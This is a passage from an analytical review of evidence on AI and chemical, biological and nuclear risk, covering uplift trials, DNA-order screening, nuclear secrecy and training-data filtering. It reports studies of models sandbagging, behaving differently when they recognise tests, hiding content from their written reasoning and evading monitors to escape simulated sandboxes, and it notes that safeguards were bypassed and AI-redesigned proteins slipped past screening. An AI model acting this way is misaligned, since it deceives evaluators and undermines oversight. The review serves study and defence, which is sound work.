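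The reliability thresholds deserve less weight. Gupta and colleagues set each one at the share of known plots that had led to the use of a weapon, which was 55% for chemical plots (214 of 387) and 7% for radiological plots (3 of 42). The figure for the chemical plans was 11%, far below their own threshold but above the radiological one. The historical record also counts small attacks, whereas the study's plans aimed at large ones. A separate threshold for mass casualties has even weaker support, because no radiological or biological plot in the record had caused 100 casualties and the researchers had to extrapolate from smaller incidents. These problems don't affect the finding of material uplift, which came from comparing participants with and without the model.

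The rule requires uplift in both creating and revising plans, but Gupta and colleagues describe significant radiological uplift only for creating them. Their recommendation for further work also mentions only help with creating plans, and they call the radiological result "slightly above" the threshold in a table comparing their study with others. The result is best read as a modest effect that justified further study. Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the estimates of their success are specialists' opinions.

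In response, the developer added training examples aimed at the problem and updated the system that moderates conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it, but they give no figures for the retest. The result is also evidence only about the product, not about an altered copy of the model.

### Chemical knowledge and automated laboratories

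The chemical weapons treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, has begun its own study of AI. In March 2026 a working group of 15 specialists from universities, government bodies and industry reported to it after a year of meetings. The group's report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reviews published research and expert presentations. The group ran no trials of its own, so the report is more useful for understanding how chemical risks might change than for judging how large they are.

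The working group starts from the same obstacles that are discussed in the debate about biology. Making highly toxic chemicals has historically required long practical experience, ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers. Software can now do part of the planning that once required an experienced chemist. The group concludes that this lowers technical barriers, but does not suggest that the other barriers have gone.

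In the best-known example of misuse in chemistry, researchers who wanted to demonstrate the danger showed that a commercial drug-discovery model could propose tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The OPCW treats this as evidence that such models can reduce the expertise needed to search for harmful substances. It is weaker evidence that they make weapons easier to produce, because someone would still have to make the molecule, and it would have to be stable and as toxic as predicted. Existing chemical weapons are also harmful enough for most purposes, so it's unclear how many attackers would need a new one.

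The working group also counts accidental misuse, such as when someone relies too heavily on a model's output or doesn't know that a substance falls under the treaty. The distinction matters for policy because training and warnings might prevent these mistakes but wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

The report's most distinctive concern is laboratory automation, of which it describes two kinds. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site do the physical work. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the last one. A provider can combine the two, so that a remote customer sets a goal and the system works towards it.

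This changes the argument about tacit knowledge, because a novice may not need to learn practical skills if the machines supply them. OPCW specialists expect that as reliance on human expertise falls, the signs of a weapons programme will differ from those governments are used to looking for. For example, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may reveal only part of a programme if the customer never buys either.

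Still, anyone who uses a remote laboratory has to go through the company that owns it. The company holds the materials, knows the customer's account and can record every instruction, which gives it more oversight than a university has of a locked private workshop. The working group recommends building controls into these services, such as identity checks on customers and screening of their requests. It also cites a review that found the safety and security concerns appeared manageable, provided that people remain clearly accountable and the systems are secure.

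Automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. A RAND paper that the OPCW cites found only 15 organisations offering cloud laboratories, though the equipment is becoming more standardised and easier to buy. The working group wants the OPCW to follow the field systematically and run practical exercises, because it can't yet tell how quickly access will spread.

It also recommends a list of indicators that would help national authorities recognise misuse. The suggested categories are broad:

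- work on controlled or highly toxic chemicals with no legitimate context
- unusual or escalating patterns of requests
- attempts to hide who is making a sensitive request
- rapid development of new ingredients with no clear commercial or scientific reason

All of these indicators could describe innocent behaviour. A company may conceal its interest in a molecule from competitors, and a toxicologist may routinely ask about dangerous chemicals. Most of the indicators depend on knowing what counts as legitimate, which is also the difficulty with the treaty's test of purpose. They would be more useful for selecting cases for human review than for establishing guilt. The working group proposes to develop the list in workshops with member states and to keep revising it.

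The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it can't impose any of this on technology companies. The working group suggests keeping a current list of companies that offer chemical planning tools, telling them about the treaty and encouraging them to check their users. It also wants the OPCW to use AI itself, for instance to predict the properties of poorly understood chemicals so that inspectors can choose suitable detectors and protective equipment before they encounter those chemicals.

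### Can biological tests stand in for chemical ones?

Several writers complain that AI companies test carefully for biological risk but assume that the results also cover chemistry. *It's time we took chem out of chem-bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this an unwritten assumption and argues for treating chemical security as a separate field. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article, gives the example of OpenAI, which puts biological and chemical ability in one category and uses biological tests to judge when a model has reached a high level of risk. The article warns that chemical ability could rise unnoticed while biological scores stay level.

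*Mind the Chemical Gap* attributes the complaint to the OPCW itself, and describes the March report as the first acknowledgement at treaty level that combining the two has a drawback. The report contains no such statement and does not discuss using biological tests in place of chemical ones. In discussing how developers might test their models, it takes a proposal that others had designed for biological tools and suggests that "analogous approaches may be relevant" to chemical ones. That is closer to the practice the article criticises than to a criticism of it. The article also cites an independent commentary on the report, but that commentary dates from November 2025, four months before the report came out.

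Other evidence supports the complaint better than that citation does. In the four-domain study, the same model had far more expert-level conversations in chemistry than in biology, and there was no sign that results in one domain could predict results in the other. Nearly all the earlier human trials listed were about biology, which suggests that chemistry has had much less attention in the studies that give the most direct evidence.

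However, chemistry does have public benchmarks. *Mind the Chemical Gap* lists several, including one with more than 30,000 items, that measure what models know about hazardous chemistry or whether they refuse to discuss it. The main gap is in studies of what people can do with models' answers. The article puts more emphasis, though, on the lack of a test that measures whether a model can help analysts find signs of a chemical weapons programme in public information.

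It is reasonable to put biology first because a contagious disease, unlike a chemical, can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. That is a reason to spend more on biological tests, but it doesn't show that those tests measure chemical risk. Hersman and Nelson also worry that a narrow focus on pandemics could mean missing early warnings, because someone who explores a chemical attack today may be preparing for a biological one later. They give no example of this happening.

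### Nuclear material and scattered information

The usual view is that knowledge matters least for nuclear weapons, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) supports it. The Forum is an industry body that also helped pay for the laboratory trial in Cambridge. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation for specialists in AI and nuclear security. They concluded in January 2026 that the main bottleneck for an attacker is access to high-quality nuclear material, more than hazardous knowledge.

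Past thefts also suggest that nuclear material is hard both to acquire and to keep. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 23 known thefts or unauthorised transfers of the most sensitive nuclear materials. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of these cases, though the database can't include thefts that nobody discovered.

The Frontier Model Forum reached its conclusion without examining weapon design. The participants decided they could not make much progress on design without classified information, so they looked instead at theft of material and sabotage of civilian nuclear sites. In the nuclear part of the four-domain study, participants planned how to obtain and move material but did not design a weapon. Neither source therefore rules out that a model might help with design.

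The Frontier Model Forum's members also have an interest in the answer, because if nuclear material is the main obstacle to an attack, most of the work of prevention falls to the operators of nuclear sites and not to AI companies. The Forum suggests that it may be more appropriate to concentrate on strengthening those sites than on what AI models can do. This is plausible, and specialists outside the AI industry have long said much the same about material, but the recommendation to concentrate on sites deserves more scrutiny than the finding about material.

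Information can still be harmful despite this finding. Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of protection, so an intruder who defeats one still faces the others. Part of that protection depends on outsiders not knowing how a particular site is laid out and guarded, which is knowledge that has little to do with physics.

Much of this information is scattered across public sources, because the civilian nuclear industry has long tried to be open about safety. Openness was less risky when people had to request each document and piece the contents together by hand. The workshop participants worry that a model could do this quickly, draw conclusions not found in any single document, and so reduce the expertise and resources an attacker needs. They also suggest that AI could help deceive a site's staff. The Frontier Model Forum calls these concerns preliminary and reports no tests of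 them. It notes that other critical infrastructure faces the same problem.

Removing dangerous facts from a model would be hard because a nuclear site's safety report might help residents prepare for an emergency and also help an intruder. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that safeguards could be applied to the model, or that the nuclear industry could publish less. Publishing less would also limit what human researchers can find, which would somewhat weaken public scrutiny of nuclear safety.

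### Could AI replace scarce expertise?

In contrast to the emphasis on material, Brent and McKelvey argue that AI could supply expertise that used to be rare. Their argument is about biology, but their historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. The four-domain results cast doubt on this kind of inference from one field to another. The case shows that a determined person can learn some difficult chemistry alone, but it is weak evidence about biology and weaker evidence about nuclear weapons.

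The argument that AI could aid nuclear weapons development is stronger for states. A government that already has nuclear material, or can produce it, has overcome the obstacle that stops most other groups. Its progress may then depend on how many trained scientists and engineers it has and how fast they can work. According to the US Department of Energy's *AI* page, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, uses AI to speed up simulations and is exploring its use in work ranging from materials discovery to manufacturing. The agency thinks this could drastically reduce the time needed to field a new weapon.

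The United States has decades of test data and some of the world's most experienced weapons scientists, so a country starting from little may not see the same gains. Those gains still show that saving expertise and time can be worthwhile even where material is plentiful. The two views are compatible because they apply to different attackers. Better knowledge changes little for a small group without material, but it could shorten the programme of a state that has material and few specialists. No public trial has measured by how much.

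### The secrecy problem

A company can test a model's knowledge of biology by hiring virologists and writing difficult questions, and it can publish the scores. Testing knowledge of nuclear weapons is harder because much of it is secret and private companies are not allowed to see it. To check a model's answer about weapon design, a company would need the correct one, and an accurate answer key would itself be secret. The Frontier Model Forum adds that without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to work out how harm might occur or what level of ability should worry them.

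The US government fills part of the gap. According to the Department of Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration leads official testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. It has also worked with Anthropic on a classifier for nuclear conversations. Its specialists can compare a model's answers with what they know to be true, but they can't publish the comparison in any detail, so outsiders can't check the result.

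US law makes the problem harder still. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the special nuclear material they need, and using that material to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret as soon as anyone produces it, whereas most other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

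In 1979 the government tried to apply this to a journalist. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, said he had pieced it together from public documents, interviews and visits to government plants. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that information from public sources could become subject to secrecy if someone combined it in a way that seriously endangered the country.

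In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish the article while the case continued. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide to building a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He was in effect concerned about uplift to states rather than individuals. He later declined to lift the order, even after it emerged that officials had mistakenly placed related government reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos.

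The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never ruled. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter from another private researcher that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. No higher court has settled whether the government may suppress what a private citizen has assembled from public sources, so the case is a weak precedent, but the law remains in force.

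The definition of restricted data depends on what the information is about, not where it came from. Read literally, it could cover an answer that a language model assembled entirely from public text, although the *Progressive* case offers no firm guide to how a court would treat one. A company's staff might not recognise such an answer, because doing so takes knowledge they aren't allowed to have. Filtering secret documents out of the training data would not necessarily prevent such answers, since Morland said he had used none.

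Hersman and Nelson propose joint teams with access to both government secrets and companies' private information. They point out that each side lacks knowledge the other has. Officials know about threats but don't fully know what the models can do or how suspicious users behave. The Frontier Model Forum also wants tests that need no classified information. Companies could share and repeat these tests freely, but the tests would be proxies, and only people with clearance could check how well they represented the secret knowledge.

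## How dangerous content can escape detection

An AI company can let a dangerous answer through because its staff aren't allowed to see nuclear secrets and so don't recognise the danger. Checks on AI systems, DNA orders and weapons programmes also miss things for other reasons. Dangerous and harmless requests can look the same, and a check against a list can miss whatever isn't on it. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A government's ability to hide a weapons programme may also improve faster than inspectors' ability to find it.

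Failures to detect dangerous content are hard to count because they usually leave no trace. A company learns about many false positives because harmless users complain when a check blocks them, but someone whose dangerous request gets through has no reason to report it. To estimate how much a check misses, researchers have to test it with their own dangerous examples, and the estimate covers only the kinds of example they thought of.

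### Requests that look alike

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal what the user intends, as Anthropic found with its five biological cases. If a toxicologist and a would-be poisoner send the same message, a check based only on that message has to either block both or answer both.

A standard rule of probability shows how much a check can learn from a message:

odds of bad intent after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

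The likelihood ratio is how many times more often people with bad intent send a given message than other people do. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask a certain question means harm. If they word it as everyone else does, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Now suppose the account's history contains something 100 times as common among people who mean harm as among others. The odds that this user means harm rise to about one in 1,000, which may justify human review, although nearly all such users are still harmless.

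A check on single messages leaves out most of the useful context, including the rest of the conversation, the user's earlier requests and the institution behind the account. It therefore can't detect when individually harmless pieces add up to something dangerous.

Wider checks require a company to keep and examine more of its users' conversations, most of which are private matters. Legitimate research also produces long series of related technical questions, so a pattern that looks worrying may come from a doctoral project. Even the fullest account history covers only a small part of what a person reads and does. Filtering training data involves the same ambiguity, since no one can tell from a document who will eventually benefit from it.

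Some failures occur because people deliberately bypass safeguards. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

### How companies screen DNA orders

Misses are easier to measure in the screening of DNA orders, because researchers can run known examples through the software and count how many it flags. Laboratories routinely buy DNA made to order. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this a key choke point, because it is where a digital design turns into physical instructions for making a protein. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its close relative RNA.)

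*Beyond sequence similarity* describes how companies usually screen orders. Software compares each order with a database of known "sequences of concern", which specialists define mainly by the organism they come from. If the order's best match is one of these, the software flags it. Otherwise, the company can clear it. Many companies also check who the customer is, which the paper treats as an independent safeguard against deliberate misuse but not as a substitute for checking the sequence.

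Screening software does well on the material it was built for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compiled a set of test sequences based on current screening recommendations and sent it to the developers of several tools without revealing the answers. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool flagged more than 95% of the sequences of concern and correctly classified more than 97% of all the sequences. These baseline figures show how the tools handle known threats, not how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

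Screening tools can also differ in what they are meant to flag. Specialists broadly agreed that companies should screen orders, but had no shared standard for what counts as a sequence of concern. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* compared four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences, including those from controlled organisms and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives and ordinary laboratory organisms. All four systems gave the same result for more than 80% of the sequences, which could still leave up to 220,000 in dispute. The researchers then worked with specialists on common rules, which now cover viruses with human pandemic potential, controlled toxins and some important classes of low-risk genes.

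Many disputed sequences may be harmless genes from dangerous organisms rather than dangerous sequences that somebody missed. *Beyond sequence similarity* lists the needless flagging of such genes among the method's weaknesses. Without an agreed definition of a dangerous sequence, the same result can be a miss by one company's standard and a correct clearance by another's, so nobody can give a single error rate for the industry.

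### The 2025 test of redesigned proteins

Comparing sequences works as a safeguard only if dangerous proteins resemble those already in the database. AI design software weakens that assumption because it can propose a protein that has a different sequence from a known one but may still do the same thing. Microsoft researchers and their collaborators, several of them from companies that make DNA or screening software, wanted to know whether the screening tools in use would detect such proteins.

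In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available design software to create variants of proteins of concern. They found that nucleic acid screening tools could not detect the variants reliably and missed thousands of them. The group then helped develop and deploy updates that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins.

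The number of missed variants overstates the danger. An altered protein may not work at all, and software only predicted which variants would, so the improvement among the variants most likely to work matters more than the total. Obtaining the DNA is also only one obstacle, since a person would still need the laboratory skill that most novices in the Cambridge trial lacked.

Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wrote a first technical report in October 2023, but the paper appeared in *Science* two years later, after the updates. Security researchers often treat software flaws similarly, helping to fix them before describing them in public. The group also put its sensitive data under controlled access. This makes the work harder for outsiders to check, but a full set of the missed variants would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse them.

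The same researchers have since given four of the updated tools a harder test. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, they report that two detected the altered material robustly without further changes and exceeded the standard in the US government's screening framework. Upgraded versions of the other two also improved. The researchers still call it urgent to develop other kinds of screening, because design software will keep changing too.

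*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening sequences by what they do instead of by their similarity to known ones. In principle, this would catch a dangerous protein unlike any on the list and clear a harmless gene from a dangerous organism. The software would have to predict function well enough for companies to act on its results. A comment collected by the Science Media Centre, which gathers experts' reactions for journalists, identifies predicting dangerous proteins that do not yet exist as a significant challenge for the future. Comparison with known sequences will probably remain the main method until someone solves that problem.

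Order screening also cannot catch DNA made without an order. James Diggans, a co-author of the 2025 paper, says in the chemical engineering magazine CEP's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that makers of synthesis equipment can check their customers much as DNA companies do. He describes the aim as several layers of control, so that if one fails to stop someone, another still may.

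### Models that recognise a test

AI models, unlike DNA sequences, can react to being tested, which creates two problems for anyone relying on the results.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This recognition may appear in the model's answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand, or researchers may find it only by examining the model's internal workings. A model is sandbagging when it deliberately scores lower than it could. A model may recognise a test and still answer as usual, or it may sandbag because it was instructed to, without recognising the test.

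Both problems weaken reassuring results much more than alarming ones. Correct answers to hard virology questions show that a model has the knowledge, whatever purpose it infers for the questions, while poor answers may mean either that it lacks the knowledge or that it is withholding it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose evaluators start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Models without the ability always score low, and models with it score low only 5% of the time, by chance. A low score then leaves about a 5% chance that the model has the ability. If some capable models hold back, so that capable models score low 30% of the time, a low score leaves a 23% chance.

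It is uncertain how often models deliberately underperform. AISI, which has studied more than 30 advanced systems, covered the subject in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the report found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when researchers prompted them to, but found no evidence yet of models doing so spontaneously. The lack of evidence is reassuring about the models of 2025, but because models can underperform when prompted, a low score from a model whose instructions evaluators can't see deserves little trust. AISI also published a trial of ten methods for detecting underperformance in December 2025.

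A model that refuses to answer test questions can underperform even if it isn't scheming. An evaluator who counts refusals as wrong answers will underestimate what the model knows.

Evaluation awareness has become common in the newest models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) describes results from pre-release tests. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to an article on the findings by the Chinese news site ifeng Tech. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

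The 96% figure comes from a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), not of CBRN knowledge. It also doesn't show that considering the possibility changed the model's behavior.

A lower figure from Anthropic is closer to what evaluators need. The company had reviewers look inside the model during automated tests of its behaviour, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic's system card for giving little or no estimate of which way those choices moved, or how far. The criticism is fair, because the results make a model look safer than it is if it behaves better under test,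 and less safe if it behaves worse.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Giving the right purpose and giving a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

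This makes the usual worry more precise, because the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the testers wanted to find out. Many tests of weapons-related knowledge have an obvious purpose. For example, a model can easily recognise a long set of questions about laboratory problems in virology as a virology exam. However, Hsu and Arnesen studied agents' behaviour, not their knowledge, so it remains unknown whether models' CBRN scores shift in the same way.

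Developers can rely less on any one test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets out three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to make a model misbehave. A model is least likely to mistake real use for a test, but monitoring real use happens after release, when a dangerous answer may already have reached someone.

### Reasoning that monitors can't see

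One way to catch a model holding back is to read what it writes while working on a problem, since any reasoning about whether to give a wrong answer is evidence. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

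Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December post, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Ifeng Tech reports that AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models AISI had tested before. When a model can work out more without writing it down, people who read its reasoning will learn less.

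Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to do this consistently over tens of thousands of words. AISI saw models do this only when explicitly instructed, and it has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

In another experiment, models had to try to escape simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The tested version had its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

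None of these experiments involved weapons, but developers use the same kinds of monitoring to check whether test results are genuine and to supervise agents, including those that do scientific work. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Hidden nuclear programmes

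Governments also try to detect whole weapons programmes, which leave more evidence than conversations do. For nuclear weapons, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit declared sites, while states with satellites and intelligence services look for undeclared ones. Inspectors mostly missed a large secret programme in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA gained wider inspection powers as a result.

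Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, ask whether AI could make such failures more common. They reduce the contest to a single number, the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is a state's ability to conceal a programme at time t, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect one. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30, and a negative index means that detection is ahead. The numbers have no units and are not measurements. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect a consensus that detection has a meaningful advantage today, and they present the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast.

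The two abilities grow differently. Concealment follows an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is time in years, and g sets the speed of growth. P(t) initially doubles about every three years under "Limited AI", every 25 months under "Disruptive AI" and every seven months under "Transformative AI". Detection rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve it after a crisis. The ordinary path adds five points in year 3 and four in year 7. The more ambitious "moonshot" path adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and makes detection more responsive to a lead. Combining the three speeds of AI progress with the two detection paths gives six scenarios.

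Finally, Allison and Herzog assume an average of one secret attempt every 20 years, based on about ten technically advanced states each having a 0.5% chance a year of starting one. They compare this rate with the number of secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody discovered. They also run a version in which states become up to four times as likely to try once concealment is far ahead of detection.

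The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot detection | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Moonshot detection, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in detection removes nearly all of the risk if AI improves slowly, but barely helps if AI improves very fast, unless the investment also discourages states from trying to build nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest case governments would gain more from restricting the technology, or from giving states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons, than from better detectors.

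These results depend mostly on when concealment overtakes detection. Under the model's formulas, a programme has about a 98% chance of discovery when detection is ten points ahead and about a 12% chance when it is ten points behind, so the chance falls sharply around the point where concealment takes the lead. With ordinary detection, that happens after a little over six years in the slowest scenario and after about one year in the fastest. The 33% for the fastest scenario is close to the highest figure the model can produce unless more states are tempted to try, because it assumes only half an attempt per decade on average and that at least 10% of attempts are always discovered.

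Allison and Herzog write that raising the 10% minimum chance of detection to 15% would halve the number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios, but their own formula gives a fall of about 6%. The error doesn't affect the table, but it weakens their case that raising this minimum is one of the best ways to spend money.

A deeper objection is that AI may not help states conceal nuclear programmes at all. Allison and Herzog discuss Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they often did with earlier equipment. They reply that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who know how to use it. This is plausible for computing work, but it barely addresses the production of nuclear material, which specialists regard as the main bottleneck. If production remains slow and conspicuous, concealment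 could stall well below the model's threshold, however good AI becomes at everything else.

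## Filtering the training data of language models

Filtering the training data is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, while screening, testing and monitoring look for such knowledge that the model already has. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

A filter has to remove enough dangerous knowledge to matter without removing too much useful science. For an open-weight model, the missing knowledge should also be hard to restore. Four public experiments since August 2025 have measured how well filtering meets these requirements, though all four used fairly small language models and harmless test material.

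### How filtering works

The developer first has to define what to filter out. "Weapons knowledge" is too vague for software to act on, so researchers usually work from two sets of example documents, one that specialists consider worrying and one on neighbouring subjects that the model should still learn about. Public research mostly uses stand-ins for the dangerous material. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about background knowledge related to weapons. A collection of scientific papers accompanies its biology questions.

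The next step is to find candidate documents. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, and running an AI model over all of them would be expensive. Ordinary software can search for words typical of the subject much more cheaply, and documents with few or none of these words go straight into the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cleared more than 90% of their documents this way.

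A classifier then scores how likely each remaining document is to belong to the target category. Words alone are a poor guide, because a news report about an outbreak, a vaccine study and a worrying paper may use many of the same ones. The developer removes every document that scores above a cut-off the developer has chosen.

Finally, the developer trains the model and tests it. To isolate the effect of the filter, researchers train a second model on the same amount of unfiltered text and compare the two models' dangerous and harmless knowledge. The most informative tests of harmless knowledge cover neighbouring subjects such as general biology, where a filter that removes too much would probably do damage before it affected history or programming.

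### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose a training set has a million documents, 1,000 of them dangerous, and a classifier scores how likely each document is to be dangerous. With a high cut-off, the filter removes only documents with very high scores, perhaps 600 dangerous ones and 1,000 harmless ones. With a low cut-off, it might remove 950 dangerous documents and 40,000 harmless ones. The low cut-off leaves 50 dangerous documents instead of 400, but it removes about 4% of the harmless documents, and many of those removed are probably scientific.

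Which is better depends on how often documents repeat each other. If the 400 dangerous documents that remain cover the same facts as the 600 that were removed, the model may learn those facts anyway. Removing harmless documents by mistake also matters less when there is repetition, since others usually cover the same science. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Their accompanying article, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, concludes that removing too little is the more common problem, because models that had lost about a tenth of their training data did almost as well on most tests.

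Filtering also becomes much less effective when the classifier's error rate rises even slightly, as Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by adding errors to a good classifier's output. A poor classifier could still keep out most of the unwanted knowledge if they set a very low cut-off for removing text and trained a large enough model, but the model then did somewhat worse at everything else.

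Knowledge lost through filtering is noticed only if someone tests for it, because users complain about blocked questions but not about papers missing from a training set.

### Anthropic's one-third reduction

Anthropic's researchers tried to remove information about all four kinds of weapon. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) first compared six kinds of classifier on documents that an AI model had written. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A large Claude model following written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but it was too expensive to run over the whole training set. The researchers instead used a much smaller model that had learned from labelled examples and scored 0.94.

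Chen and colleagues also tried adding the large model as a second check. The model trained on the resulting data answered dangerous questions slightly better than one trained on unfiltered data, even though the second check should have improved the filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the AI-written ones they had used to compare classifiers. A classifier's score is therefore weak evidence of how filtering with it will affect a model.

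With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each figure with a margin of 0.4 points. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing alone would give 25%. Anthropic's headline figure of 33% compares the fall with the unfiltered model's lead over guessing:

relative reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. At the extremes of both margins of error, the reduction could range from about 25% to 41%.

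If the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, it knew about 12 answers in every 100 before filtering and about 8 afterwards. The filter removed a third of the measured knowledge, but the experiment used what Anthropic calls a medium-sized model, which barely beat guessing even without the filter. It's therefore hard to say how the same filter would affect a model that knows most of the answers.

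The tests of harmless abilities were more encouraging, with no significant drop at the chosen cut-off in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, programming or mathematics, though the mathematics results were noisy. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, and left that for future work.

### Deep Ignorance and tamper resistance

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research lab), the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published their study of that question in the same month. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This was enough training for the unfiltered model to score 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so this baseline had more measurable knowledge than Anthropic's model.

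Their filter combined a word search with a classifier. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. For the main body of training data, however, the models they tested relied on the word search alone, so most of the results come from a fairly crude filter. It removed every document the search caught, which was 8.42% of the total. One version of the filter added the classifier for the last phase of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

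The researchers also found that someone who knew no biology could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by picking the longest answer every time. They made two harder versions of the test, one without the questions that models could answer from the choices alone, and another in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The same weakness may affect Anthropic's result, since some of the 8.7 points could have come from skill at taking tests.

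O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities overall. But EleutherAI's article reports small losses on a broad test of academic knowledge with the stricter filter, and no notable loss with the version that included the classifier.

To measure tamper resistance, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the missing subject, as an attacker might. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps (updates to the model's parameters) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps.

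The difference was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The comparison safeguard, which the researchers had added after pretraining, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models learned nothing new about the missing subject. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for innocent purposes and could accidentally remove a weaker safeguard.

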